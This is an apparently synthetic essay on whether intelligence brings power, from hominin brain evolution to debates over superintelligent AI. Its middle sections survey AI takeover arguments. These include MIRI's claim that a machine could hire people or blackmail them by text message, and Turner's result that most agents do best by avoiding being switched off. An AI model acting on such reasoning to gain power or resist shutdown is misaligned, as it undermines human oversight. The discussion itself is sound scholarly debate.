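# Does greater intelligence bring power, and why did evolution not make humans smarter?

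## What intelligence, power and fitness mean, and how the human brain grew

Humans decide the fate of most other large animals, and the common explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Yet evolution has left most people far less intelligent than the smartest people alive, which is surprising if intelligence is so useful.

How odd it is that evolution did not make humans smarter depends on the sense in which intelligence is worth having. A trait can be worth having because it lets its owner get things done or because it leaves its owner with more descendants. Natural selection responds only to the number of descendants.

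### Three quantities that can come apart

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* begins with a similar idea, "versatility in solving novel problems." Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* notes that intelligence is hard to measure and even to define. Researchers therefore use stand-ins such as skull volume, an IQ score or an animal's success at one learning task, but these can mislead badly. For example, a cow's brain is well over 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet cows are no smarter than mice.

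Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims for, even when others resist. Individuals, groups and whole species can have it.

Fitness is the expected number of surviving descendants an individual leaves, relative to others in its population. Because fitness is relative, a person who raises three children is fitter where the neighbours raise two than where they raise four.

A trait can make a group more powerful while lowering the relative fitness of the individual who carries it. Suppose a woman in a fishing village invents a better net. She loses some fishing time while she works on it, and then everyone copies her. Before the net, each villager could expect to raise 2 surviving children. Afterwards, the others can expect 2.2 and she can expect 2.15. The village eats better and can better defend itself against its neighbours, but she has gained less than everyone else in it.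 If inventiveness passed directly from parent to child and these numbers held in every generation, the inventive share of the village would fall from 5 per cent to about half a per cent in a hundred generations.

The opposite case is the chicken. More than twenty billion chickens are alive at any moment, and they control neither where they live nor when they die. (Strictly, fitness compares individuals inside one population, so a head count for a species is only a loose counterpart of it.)

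Intelligence also doesn't guarantee a large population. Scientific American reports that chimpanzees in Uganda often reach a grove of fruit trees to find the local monkeys already stripping it. Although the chimpanzees have brains twice the size of the monkeys' and a far more flexible diet, competition from these specialists still severely limits their population. The flexibility helps only when the climate changes and the fruit trees disappear.

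### What natural selection needs, and what it ignores

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and that offspring inherit the differences. Without inheritance, the process only sorts individuals, as a stream separates pebbles from sand, and does not make the next generation better adapted.

Selection is directional when individuals nearer one end of a trait's range consistently leave more descendants, so that the population's average moves that way. Breeders estimate the shift in the average from one generation to the next, R, with the equation R = h²S. S is the parents' average, weighted by how many offspring each has, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up. The average does not shift if h²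 is zero, however large S is. If the parents average 2 centimetres taller than the population and h² is 0.5, their children will average 1 centimetre taller than the previous generation did.

Even a heritable advantage may not spread if it involves a trade-off, in which improving one trait worsens another that also affects fitness. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, explains that trade-offs should be common because most traits depend on many genes, and those genes typically influence many traits at once. Favouring one trait will therefore probably destabilise others that matter as much or more. In his view, selection mostly removes the less fortunate extremes from a population and seldom drives it steadily in one direction. The human brain has at least one obvious drawback, since it makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but burns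 20 per cent of its resting calories.

A variant spreads because its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals under present conditions, whatever the effect on the species later. Whole species also compete and die out, and Tattersall thinks their fates shaped the large patterns of evolution more than the fates of individuals did. But extinction only removes existing species. It cannot give a population a trait in advance that would be useful in ten thousand years.

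### From an ape's brain to a modern one

Intelligence does not fossilise, so the record consists of tools and braincases, whose internal (endocranial) volume closely tracks brain size. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. The oldest skull assigned to the human line, a *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* skull from Chad, is about 7 million years old, so either the genetic estimate is somewhat too young or the skull belongs on another branch of the ape family tree. *Sahelanthropus* had a brain of 360–370 millilitres, slightly smaller than the living chimpanzee average of 405 millilitres.

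The table lists Tattersall's figures for brain volume alongside the techniques that appeared in each period. The dates in the last three rows are the conventional rounded ones.

| Time before present | Who | Brain volume (ml) | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7 million years | *Sahelanthropus* | 360–370 (one skull) | none known |
| 3.9–3.0 million years | *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | none securely known |
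| 2.5 million years | *Australopithecus garhi* | 450 (one skull) | simple stone tools, already in use by then |
| about 1.6 million years | *Homo ergaster* | 825 | handaxes |
| 600,000–200,000 years | *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | throwing spears, tools with handles, built shelters |
| at least 175,000 to about 40,000 years | Neanderthals | 1,415 | extensive stone-tool industries |
| before the end of the last ice age | early *Homo sapiens* | 1,499 | symbolic behaviour, from about 100,000 years ago |
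| about 11,000 years | *Homo sapiens* | 1,330 (people today) | farming |
| about 5,000 years | *Homo sapiens* | as above | writing |
| about 250 years | *Homo sapiens* | as above | mechanised industry |

Brain size changed very little for more than half of this history. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, a re-evaluation of 193 fossils, found that brain volumes stayed below or slightly above 500 millilitres until roughly two million years ago. Tattersall regards the invention of stone tools, before about 2.8 million years ago, as arguably the most consequential mental innovation in human evolution. Yet the australopiths (the small-brained group that includes *Australopithecus*) who probably made these tools show no growth in brain size afterwards.

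The rise in brain size came with the genus *Homo*, and part of it reflects bigger bodies. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that brain growth at first followed body weight closely and became more independent of it only in the last 500,000 years. Not every species of *Homo* had a large brain. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 500 millilitres. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island, had a brain of about 430 millilitres and made sophisticated tools.

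Neanderthals are evidence against judging power by brain size. Their brains were larger on average than those of people today, and the largest skull in Tattersall's sample held 1,740 millilitres, yet they died out about 40,000 years ago. Early *Homo sapiens* had brains of effectively the same size, so volume alone cannot explain which of the two survived.

When *Homo sapiens* first appeared depends on which fossils are counted as members of the species. The earliest candidates come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are around 315,000 years old. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* classifies them as the oldest known members of the human lineage, with faces much like ours and brain volumes within today's range. Tattersall puts them on a separate branch, and *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* describes decades of dispute over them, starting when they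 were classified as African Neanderthals. Someone who rejects these fossils can still point to a skull from Herto in Ethiopia, which is about 160,000 years old and had a brain volume of about 1,450 millilitres. Either way, human brains reached modern size well over a hundred thousand years ago.

### Whether selection for intelligence drove the growth

Tattersall argues that the increase in brain size over the two million years shown in the table came from competition between species, rather than from clever individuals outbreeding dull ones within a species. He says that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species, with long periods without growth in between, and that larger brains evolved independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and eastern Asia.

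The most thorough statistical test contradicts Tattersall on the pattern of brain growth. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) took 285 measured or estimated cranial capacities and modelled brain size against body mass and time, separating change within each species from differences between species. They repeated the analysis across a thousand possible family trees. They also tried alternative classifications of the fossils, which matters because an apparent jump between species can come from where a researcher draws the line between them. They found that brains grew gradually within species, faster in later species, and fastest in the Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split did not help explain brain size. Their result deserves more weight on the tempo of growth than Tattersall's reading of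 species averages.

A steady trend does not prove that selection favoured larger brains, let alone intelligence. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) compared skull measurements from 87 fossils with several models of evolution. According to the University of Tübingen's account, neutral change (chance drift in traits that does not affect fitness) and long periods of stasis explain the differences within *Homo* much better than sustained directional selection does. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* instead gives evidence for selection, reporting that human skulls have accumulated about twice as much change as a constant-rate neutral model predicts. The two findings may be compatible, since the first concerns differences among members of *Homo* and the second compares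 the whole human branch with the other apes. Strong selection in some periods could produce both patterns.

The brain uses so much energy that it would be surprising if it had tripled in size for no benefit. But fossil skulls do not establish that the benefit was general intelligence, or that selection for it was ever constant. An argument that treats the end of brain growth as the end of a long, steady selection pressure therefore goes beyond the fossil evidence.

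### The gap between the brain and the power

If the Jebel Irhoud people count as the first *Homo sapiens*, about 96 per cent of our species' existence had passed before anyone farmed. If we count from Herto instead, the figure is about 93 per cent. Writing and industry came later, and humans have had the machinery with which they now reshape whole landscapes for less than a five-hundredth of the time since Herto. Average brain volume did not rise during the period when human power grew most, and Tattersall's figures suggest that it fell.

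The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because *Homo sapiens* had already spread across much of the world and outlasted every other human species long before farming began. Brains can also change in ways other than size. The Jebel Irhoud braincases are long and low, while ours are round, and in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* Simon Neubauer reports that only fossils younger than 35,000 years have the fully rounded shape of people today. He takes this as a sign that the brain's organisation kept evolving after its size had reached the modern range. Tattersall proposes instead that the brain was already capable, and that people put it to a new use when they invented language around 100,000 years ago.

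Both proposals could help to explain the spread of *Homo sapiens*, but neither explains much about the last ten thousand years, when people who already had fully modern skulls and fully developed languages went from foraging to building steam engines. The leading candidate for explaining that change is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people improve over generations beyond what any one of them could invent alone.

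### Three arguments from the same record

The argument from human dominance holds that humans control the fate of other animals because they are more intelligent, so that a more intelligent being, such as an advanced artificial intelligence, could control the fate of humans. The argument from missing selection replies that evolution would have produced more intelligence if more of it were greatly useful, and since evolution did not, it isn't. The argument from savants adds that some people far exceed the norm in a mental skill through small biological differences, so evolution could have spread such skills cheaply and did not. (A savant is a person with one or more outstanding mental skills alongside a developmental condition, a disability or a brain injury.)

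On its own, the argument from missing selection has an easy answer. Perhaps greater intelligence would have been very useful, but evolution could not produce it, or could do so only with severe harm to some other trait. Savants are supposed to rule out that answer by showing that the biological step is small. They can do this only if they are evidence about intelligence in the broad sense, not merely about calendar calculation or memory for music, and if their skills come without drawbacks large enough to affect selection.

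In the argument from human dominance, "useful" has to mean useful for power, but selection can reveal only what was useful for fitness in the populations and conditions where it took place. The woman with the net was extremely useful to her village even though her kind was dying out.

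## The argument from human dominance

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans control the fate of other large animals.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or more numerous.
3. Greater intelligence keeps bringing greater power above the human level.
4. Therefore a being much more intelligent than humans could control the fate of humans.

Humans control an animal's fate in the sense that their decisions determine whether its species survives, where it lives and how large its population is, even if the animal doesn't obey them. The conclusion is only that a more intelligent being "could" control humans, which leaves open whether it would want to. Extending the argument from animals to a being more intelligent than humans goes beyond anything people have observed, so it needs separate evidence.

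### From cleverer brains to an invasive species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Oxford Martin School's page for the book summarizes it. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans are dominant because they have cleverer brains. What happens to gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and what happens to humans would similarly depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. Bostrom also points out that "we get to make the first move," whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans.

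Bostrom shifts from "some capabilities" that only human brains have to general intelligence, which is a different idea. If the decisive capability was language, a machine that was far cleverer than people but no better at language might gain a much smaller advantage over us than humans gained over gorillas.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this situation the gorilla problem. A review from the Cato Institute quotes him as saying that gorillas have no future beyond what humans "deign to allow." Russell asks whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent. Humans could survive and still lose control of their future, just as a gorilla in a well-run reserve may be safe and well fed while people decide where the reserve ends. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* adds that a powerful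 machine could cause a disaster by miscalculating, even without bad goals. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell answers colleagues who dismiss the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), open their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the chapter "Humanity's Special Power". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*, the chapter also discusses whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart anything can get. If that ceiling were low, the argument would fail at its third step. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude something much stronger than "could". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports their view that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Human dominance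 over animals cannot establish that by itself, because it is not evidence of what a machine would try to do.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers when a weaker party can live safely beside a stronger one. Predators and prey can coexist because a predator that ate all its prey would starve. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other. A native species has neither protection against an invader that lives the same way and does it better, and if it survives, it usually has a smaller role. Bengio and colleagues think the invader is the closest comparison for advanced AI, since companies design AI systems to do what people do. The invader need not be hostile to cause harm, just as humans are now driving many species to extinction without intending to.

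This account explains how one species displaces another, but it is weaker evidence for the role of intelligence than it may seem. Invading species seldom win by being smarter. The fungus that causes chestnut blight, which has no brain, killed billions of American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to have other advantages besides better reasoning, including fast communication and the ability to run many copies at once.

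### Whether lasting longest is the same as being in control

David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans dominate ecologically and that intelligence gives them extraordinary power to achieve their ends. But he objects that people measure success by technology and control of the environment, which are exactly what intelligence produces, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. He proposes measuring success by how long a lineage lasts, which works equally well for bacteria and people. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years with little change in form, about 1,500 times as long as the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. Sharks go back more than 400 million years, and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion. Humans' total weight is also tiny compared with that of plants or bacteria.

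The factor of 1,500 is misleading because it compares a whole group of species with a single species. A fair comparison for horseshoe crabs as a group would be primates, which have existed for more than 50 million years. Klotz's examples are also all groups that survived. Trilobites had simple nervous systems too, and they died out after about 270 million years.

A proper test would compare how often large-brained and small-brained species go extinct. Klotz cites one such study, from 2016, in which Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction. Large brains lengthen pregnancy, delay weaning and limit litter size, so populations recover slowly from losses. This is better evidence than how long horseshoe crabs have existed. However, people are now the main danger to large mammals, so the finding partly reflects how well intelligent animals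 survive threats from humans, who are much more intelligent.

Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 per cent of species. Animals did better if they were small, ate many kinds of food, or lived in burrows or water. Across mass extinctions, the most consistent advantage was a wide geographic range. Klotz thinks it significant that the studies he cites don't list intelligence as a factor. It would be if researchers had tested for an effect of intelligence and found none, but he doesn't report any such test. No animal alive when the asteroid hit had anything like human intelligence, either. Klotz grants that a sufficiently intelligent species might foresee an asteroid and deal with it, though he calls this speculative. Humans also have two of the advantages he lists, since they live on every continent and eat almost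 anything, and they owe both partly to intelligence.

His remaining evidence is that humans now endanger themselves through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and damage to the climate. He suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of its own species. He infers that any intelligent species would soon acquire the means to destroy itself, because humans developed nuclear weapons only about 10,000 years after farming. One species is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Intelligence also may not be the only trait that has this effect. Some geologists think that oxygen from early cyanobacteria destroyed the methane that kept the Earth warm, freezing most of the planet and endangering the cyanobacteria themselves.

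The main reply to Klotz is that a species can survive for a long time without having much power. Horseshoe crabs came through several mass extinctions, but their survival now depends partly on human fishing quotas. Companies catch hundreds of thousands of them a year and drain part of their blood, which is used to test vaccines for contamination because it clots on contact with bacterial toxins. The fact that humans could wipe out themselves and thousands of other species in a nuclear war is also evidence of their power.

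The reply succeeds because Klotz gives a reason to doubt that intelligence is good for a species in the long run, while the argument from human dominance is about who controls whom in the meantime. If gorillas die out in two hundred years, human extinction three hundred years later will not bring them back. His point about self-made dangers does show a limit on human power, though. Humans damaged the climate without intending to, so being able to change the world a great deal does not mean being able to achieve one's aims.

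### Cats, emus and mosquitoes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski offered some comic counterexamples in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words. Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, wants his cat to get into its carrier. He may understand the cat perfectly, but his intelligence doesn't help if the cat refuses. Cegłowski thinks a machine on a server would be in the same position, because it has no usable body either. Albert Einstein could use his arms, but he would have to rely on force instead of intelligence, and the cat would have a fair chance of resisting him.

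MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that Hawking could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier. A machine with an internet connection could also hire people, trade shares, make telephone calls and rent more computers. Someone with time to spare could train the cat with rewards. MIRI adds that people are easier to influence with words than cats are, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. For example, one can pay or blackmail a person through a text message.

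The cat's victory is also smaller than it seems. Its owner chooses its home and its food, and may have had it neutered. Humans can often lose to individual animals and still control the fate of the animals' species.

Cegłowski's other example is the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers tried to help struggling farmers by shooting emus with machine guns. The birds scattered and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski describes this as a humiliating national defeat, but by the usual accounts the operation involved three soldiers with two machine guns, so it was a poor test of what Australians could do. Farmers and hunters later killed more than 50,000 emus for a government bounty in six months of 1934, and Australian law now protects the emu.

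MIRI's general reply is that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and they now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI also describes a way to eliminate a species of mosquito. Scientists would release males carrying a gene that makes them father only sons. Those sons would inherit the gene and also father only sons, until too few females remained to sustain the population. Nearly ten years after MIRI described the method, mosquitoes still plague much of the world, so they remain an exception to human control.

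The argument is limited to large animals, because small animals that breed quickly are hard to control. It still applies to humans, who are large, breed slowly and mostly live in places that are easy to locate.

### Whether intelligence is the cause

Only one species has ever had this much control over the others, so a statistical comparison cannot isolate the reason. Human dominance coincides with every trait peculiar to humans, including upright walking, accurate throwing, language and cooperation among large numbers of strangers. Edoardo Campanella (2024) notes that the human and gorilla lines separated only around ten million years ago and still share almost 98 per cent of their genes. This close kinship rules out fewer rival explanations than it might seem to, because humans acquired all of these traits after the lines separated.

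A better way to find the cause is to look at how humans exercise control. They use fences, rifles, poisons, chainsaws and hunting laws, and somebody had to think of each one. MIRI notes that designing a rifle and aiming it are both mental tasks. People do marine engineering and particle physics with the same general abilities, which evolved for quite different problems.

Strength is a poor explanation for human dominance, because gorillas are far stronger than humans. Population size is only a slightly better explanation, because it is largely a result of human power over nature, although it has since added to that power. Klotz puts the human population 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand, compared with over eight billion today, and inventions such as farming and medicine made most of that growth possible.

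Humans very probably needed their intelligence to dominate, but it was not enough by itself. Human power grew most long after brains had reached modern size, probably through cumulative culture. The argument from human dominance must also show that greater intelligence would bring more power, not only that intelligence was necessary. A car needs a working battery to start, but a better battery does not make it faster. If intelligence works the same way, humans would owe their position to it, but a more intelligent being might still gain very little power.

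### Whether an advantage in intelligence is enough

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, collects reasons to doubt that greater intelligence would let machines overpower humanity. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future.) She contrasts a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is more powerful because of what other people have discovered and how many of them work together.

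A machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would therefore have to compete with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his century, worked on it.

The most promising answer to this comes from MIRI's earlier reply to a similar point from Cegłowski. A machine can be copied, so a single rack of servers might hold several villages of Einsteins. The copies could quickly share what they learned, and all could start from the knowledge humanity has already gathered. Grace guesses that AI systems would beat people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with each other. She concludes that the importance of society may leave AI systems at least as well placed as before. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. A million copies of Einstein would win partly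 by numbers and coordination, whereas the original argument credited human dominance to intelligence rather than numbers.

Grace's other evidence comes from within human society. A person with an IQ of 130, higher than that of about 98 per cent of people, earns very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. If intelligence easily overcame every other advantage, clever people should have far more power than they do.

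Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too alike in ability for their differences to reveal much. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A rough estimate puts the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is not tiny by comparison. But chess also supports the view that greater intelligence brings power, because a large advantage is overwhelming in a contest that consists only of thinking. The weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the rating gap, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 2,000 points lower would therefore expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Grace's figures on income suggest that ordinary life is rarely a contest of that kind.

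Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and a clever newcomer may have none of them. Grace knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a disadvantage in everything else. She also points out that elephants do not rule gnats, although elephants are far more intelligent. This is evidence against a general law that more intelligent animals control less intelligent ones, but it is weaker evidence against the claim about humans, because humans can invent insecticides.

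Companies also pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. Grace considers the obvious explanations, for example that companies consist of people, who can restrain them. She replies that anyone making the argument about AI must then explain what makes a machine different. Bengio and colleagues plausibly suggest that a company needs its staff and customers, while a sufficiently capable machine might need nobody.

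Grace's evidence best supports the claim that intelligence gives a modest advantage among people who share institutions. A clever person who wants more money must still get it from employers or customers, under laws that apply to everyone. Gorillas and humans share no institutions, and the difference in intelligence between them is far larger than between people. An AI system would begin inside human institutions, without property or a vote. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether a machine far more intelligent than people could get around those institutions, or persuade people to change them. Grace doesn't claim that it couldn't, and she thinks the danger is a reasonable concern, but she sees no good reason to call disaster overwhelmingly likely.

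### Being able to take power and wanting to

Some objections that seem to be about power are really about motives. Cegłowski says that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who spent his time lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*. The example is evidence that a very intelligent being may not try to achieve much, but it doesn't show what the roommate could have achieved if he had tried. MIRI accepts that machines with limited ambitions may be possible, but doubts that companies will build them by default, because companies can earn more from systems that solve a wider range of problems.

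In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) disputes a view held by many people who worry about AI, that machines with almost any goal will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He says that anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that machines would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

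Some of those arguments are mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power an agent has in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s itself, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. Later rewards count for less in V(s), and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. They prove that situations with more options tend to bring more power. More exactly, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the situations, at least as many favour the situation with more options as favour the one with fewer. Switching an agent off leaves it no options, so most agents in the model do best by avoiding being switched off.

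Thorstad objects by imagining an additional place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers many options, so by the same theorem most agents should go there. Designers could then make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep forever and being switched off, as one might reply, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

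This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast of behaviour. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act if it had the means.

The argument from human dominance concludes only that a much more intelligent machine could take control, and none of this bears on that conclusion. People have used their power over gorillas to clear forests and hunt them for meat, but also to protect mountain gorillas, whose numbers have risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to over a thousand. If Thorstad is right about motives, humans might do well alongside such a machine, but they would depend on its restraint, as mountain gorillas now depend on human restraint.

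## Whether brains or accumulated culture made humans powerful

Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, and they also learn far more from one another. Researchers disagree about which difference did more to make humans powerful. If it was cleverness, the argument from human dominance is right about the cause. But if it was learning from others, a being much cleverer than any person could still be weak until it learned what many generations of people had worked out.

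### Outwitting an armadillo

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", surviving by reasoning about causes and acting together on plans. The psychologist Steven Pinker develops the idea in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Plants therefore evolve poisons and prey animals evolve speed or armour, while the species that eat them evolve stronger livers or sharper teeth. Each side takes many generations to respond to the other. Humans can work out in an afternoon how to defeat a defence, but the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving.

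Pinker's example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They fan smoke from burning termite nest into it, seal any other entrances where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the knot made a noise. The others dug where they heard the noise and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

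Pinker argues that reasoning of this kind evolved together with language and with cooperation between people who are not relatives, and that each made the others more valuable. People can share knowledge and still keep it, as when someone teaches a neighbour to fish, so they lose little by trading it and are rewarded for cooperating. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a leading part in explaining the human mind, and regards it as mostly another name for history.

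The hunt doesn't show how much of the hunters' success came from reasoning. Pinker himself says the hunters inherited some of their methods and improvised others. The trick with the vine may have been new that day, but it would have been useless to someone who didn't already know about the insects and the smoke. Separating the effects of reasoning from those of inherited knowledge requires cases in which intelligent people lack that knowledge.

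### Boots with five layers

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes. They deny that this explains human success, because no individual is clever enough to invent everything needed to live in even one habitat. People survive by copying techniques that earlier generations slowly improved, and they often don't know why the techniques work. Henrich makes the same case in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*.

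Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who lived through winters of −25 to −35 °C. The best parkas were made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Winter footwear had five layers. Soapstone lamps burned seal fat with a moss wick. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, so they made short ones and lashed a web of sinew to the back, probably because none of their glues would hold in the damp cold. A newcomer who worked out how to make the bow and the lamp would still lose his feet to frostbite if he could not also make the boots.

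Boyd and colleagues explain how tools such as bows can arise without a brilliant designer. A small random change to a good bow improves it about half the time, whereas a large one nearly always makes it worse. Archers can therefore improve their bows by tinkering, and each generation starts from the bows the last one left. They can also copy whoever shoots best. A man may copy the thickness, taper and plaiting of his uncle's bow when only the plaiting matters, and still end up with a better bow.

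Sometimes even flawed copying improves a design. Hunters in West Greenland could not shoot from kayaks, because the boat veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried fastening a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship, but it worked badly. Younger men copied him, made even cruder plates, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept the kayaks steady enough to shoot from, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into the modern kayak keel. Luck clearly mattered, but so did Reimer's reasoning, because he had identified the problem and was trying to solve it.

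Sometimes a person who trusts his own judgement does worse than one who copies others. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong with the food. Children seem well suited to learning such recipes. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some obviously pointless movements, children copy those too, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out and get the reward more efficiently.

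### Franklin's sailors and the lost kayaks

European explorers provided an unplanned test of what intelligence can do without local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route north of Canada, with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short, the crews set off on foot. According to Boyd's *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Netsilik Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew stayed healthy enough to complete the passage.

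The two expeditions also differed in size and health. Amundsen had six companions, while 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships, and even expert hunters might have failed to feed so many people in one place. Many of Franklin's men were probably ill by then, and lead from their tinned food may have made them sicker. These differences weaken the comparison, but they don't explain why the British had learned so little about hunting seals after more than a year and a half in the ice.

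A more serious limitation is that Franklin's men and the Netsilik were equally intelligent, so their fates show how much knowledge matters but not how much intelligence does. Intelligence limits what can be learned from others, since a chimpanzee could have lived beside the Netsilik for forty years without learning to sew a boot.

Boyd and colleagues also cite a people who lost useful techniques. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and that their snow houses lacked the usual long entrance for keeping in heat. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They were intelligent, remembered the missing tools and had every reason to reinvent them, but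 for about forty years they could not. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit took them up at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

Tasmania is the better-known case, and the more disputed. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago, and Boyd and colleagues say that its tools gradually became simpler. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians neither made bone tools nor ate scaly fish, although their ancestors had done both. Henrich explained the losses in 2004 with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better. Average skill then changes in each generation by

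Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. With more people, somebody is more likely to surpass the master. Skill holds steady at a population of about 620 if α is seven times β, and at about 1,670 if α is eight times β. On this view, Tasmania had too few people to maintain its hardest skills.

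Critics doubt both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on climate and the risk of going hungry. The philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence does not support a general link between population size and complexity. Tasmanians may also have given up fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort. The Polar Inuit are much stronger evidence, because their behaviour showed that they wanted the lost tools back.

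### Toddlers, apes and a rolling wheel

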